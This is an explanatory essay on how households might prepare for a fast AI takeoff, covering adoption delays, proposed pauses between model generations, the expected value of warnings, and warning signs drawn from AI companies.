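Anthropic's experience suggests that AI can speed up individual workers more than it speeds up their company. In informal polls, employees guessed that AI let them work up to 12 times faster, yet METR found that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. METR gave the polls little weight, but even if one worker does get faster, the company speeds up only until somebody has to wait for an experiment, a decision or a colleague. Hospitals, banks and builders also have to wait for regulators, contracts and customers.

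Suppose AI that can do all of an accountant's work arrives in January 2028. Her firm tests it for six months, waits another year for its old software contract to expire, and keeps its staff for one more tax season. She loses her job in April 2030. If she had started saving $1,500 a month when the AI arrived, she would have $40,500 by then. Her savings would be as useful as in a gradual takeoff, even though this one was fast by almost any definition.

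In Joe's calculation, a saved dollar became worth about 1.57 when half of his fast takeoffs followed a period of disruption in which he could spend it. The same arithmetic applies if the disruption comes after the takeoff, provided that people keep control of AI and his money keeps its value.

Because of the delay in the economy, a household can reasonably expect more time to prepare for losing a salary than for a cyberattack or an engineered disease, which could come before growth picks up. However, new firms run almost entirely by AI could end the delay abruptly by taking customers from the old ones.

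### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Companies or governments could also deliberately slow the takeoff. In November 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies use a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause. Pachocki wants companies to agree not to cross certain limits, based partly on pretraining loss, until they can monitor their models better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but points out that pretraining loss doesn't measure what models gain in the second stage of training, when they learn to solve problems and write code.

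Critics attack Amodei's plan from both sides. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Lifland and colleagues want far more than a short wait, favouring an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They warn that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher.

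For a household, 90 days is enough for errands but not for a change of career.

| Step | Time needed | Possible in a 90-day wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy files and buy two weeks' supplies | Days | Yes |
| Take a short course | Three months | Just |
| Retrain and find a new job, as Ana would | 14 months | No |
| Save Ana's $33,000 at $1,000 a month | 33 months | No, only $3,000 of it |
| Obtain another citizenship | Usually years | No |

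If the takeoff passed through four generations of much stronger models, four waits would add 8 to 12 months in total, still less than Ana needs. The household might not know a wait had begun unless the company had to announce it. A wait could help the household more by giving researchers time to find a dangerous fault, or politicians time to act on one.

### What a warning is worth

Someone who expects a warning can put off buying protection until they need it. Suppose a protection costs 100 and there is a 30 percent chance of needing it. A person who is sure to get a warning in time can wait, and will spend 30 on average (0.3 × 100). Without a warning, they must pay 100 now or do without. Being able to wait therefore saves an average of 70 compared with paying now.

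In practice the warning is uncertain, so the decision also depends on how much harm the person would suffer if they needed the protection and didn't have it. If w is the chance of a warning that leaves enough time to buy it:

average cost of waiting = 0.3 × w × 100 + 0.3 × (1 − w) × harm

| Chance of a warning in time | Cost of waiting if the harm is 500 | Cost of waiting if the harm is 200 |
|---|---|---|
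| 100% | 30 | 30 |
| 75% | 60 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 90 | 45 |
| 25% | 120 | 52.5 |
| 0% | 150 | 60 |

Buying protection now always costs 100. If the harm is 500, the person should wait when the chance of a warning is above about 42 percent, and otherwise buy now. If the harm is 200, buying in advance is never worthwhile. With a good chance of a warning, the person can wait and buy either protection if the need arises. If a fast takeoff makes a warning unlikely, they should buy protection against the larger harm immediately and mostly forget about protection against the smaller one. A fast takeoff therefore leaves fewer preparations worth making and less time to make them.

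Other people will see the same warning, and if they all want a respirator in the same week, the price could triple. Waiting then has an expected cost of 150 − 60 × w when the harm is 500, where w is the chance of a warning, so the person should wait only if w is above about 83 percent. If respirators sell out, the warning won't help anyone who hasn't already bought one.

Cash is useful when people are likely to get a warning but don't know which threat to prepare for. Supplies might cost $1,000, a course $3,000 and a move to another town $6,000, so buying all three in advance would cost $10,000. Someone who kept $6,000 in cash could pay for whichever one they turned out to need. But if takeoff left no time to spend the money, $1,000 of supplies bought in advance would be more useful than $6,000 in the bank.

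Mowshowitz rejects plans that would take too long if the crucial events come as early as 2027, and plans that would fail if they come later. For a household, that means taking the cheap, urgent steps now while keeping enough money and earning power to live on if 2030 turns out to be ordinary.

### Signs that could serve as a warning

The most useful signs come from inside AI companies, because that is where a fast takeoff would probably begin.

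| Sign | Latest reading | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A company says that AI lets it make two years' progress in one | Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its threshold for this; Cotra thinks it already has | The company chooses what to publish |
| Agents finish most long research tasks alone | 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI in October | One company's own estimate |
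| Pretraining loss keeps falling quickly | 0.156 a year at OpenAI since February | May reflect a one-time catch-up |
| Time horizons double faster | Every 3.6 months | Public models can be weaker than the ones companies use themselves |
| Employers outside software adopt AI | A quarter of American businesses | Gives no warning of a disaster |

Bond yields would be a poor warning sign, since they have tended to fall after major AI releases. For someone worried mainly about their job, hiring in their own occupation is a more direct sign than any of these signs. Hiring of young people has already weakened in some kinds of office work.

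OpenAI thinks the law should require AI companies to track and publish signs that AI is accelerating its own development. Such a rule would make waiting less risky for everyone else, because the public may now learn about a jump in ability only when a company releases a model. METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, drew on three internal models stronger than any the public had seen.

A warning sign can be worth acting on even if it is usually a false alarm. Suppose someone has a 10 percent chance of needing protection that costs $100 and prevents a $500 loss. Buying it is worthwhile if the chance of needing it is above 20 percent. They then see a sign that would appear 80 percent of the time if they were going to need the protection and 20 percent of the time if they weren't. The chance rises to about 31 percent, so they should buy, even though the alarm will be false more than two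 times in three. The same sign wouldn't justify leaving a job at a cost of $60,000 to prevent a $100,000 loss, because the chance of that loss would have to be above 60 percent.
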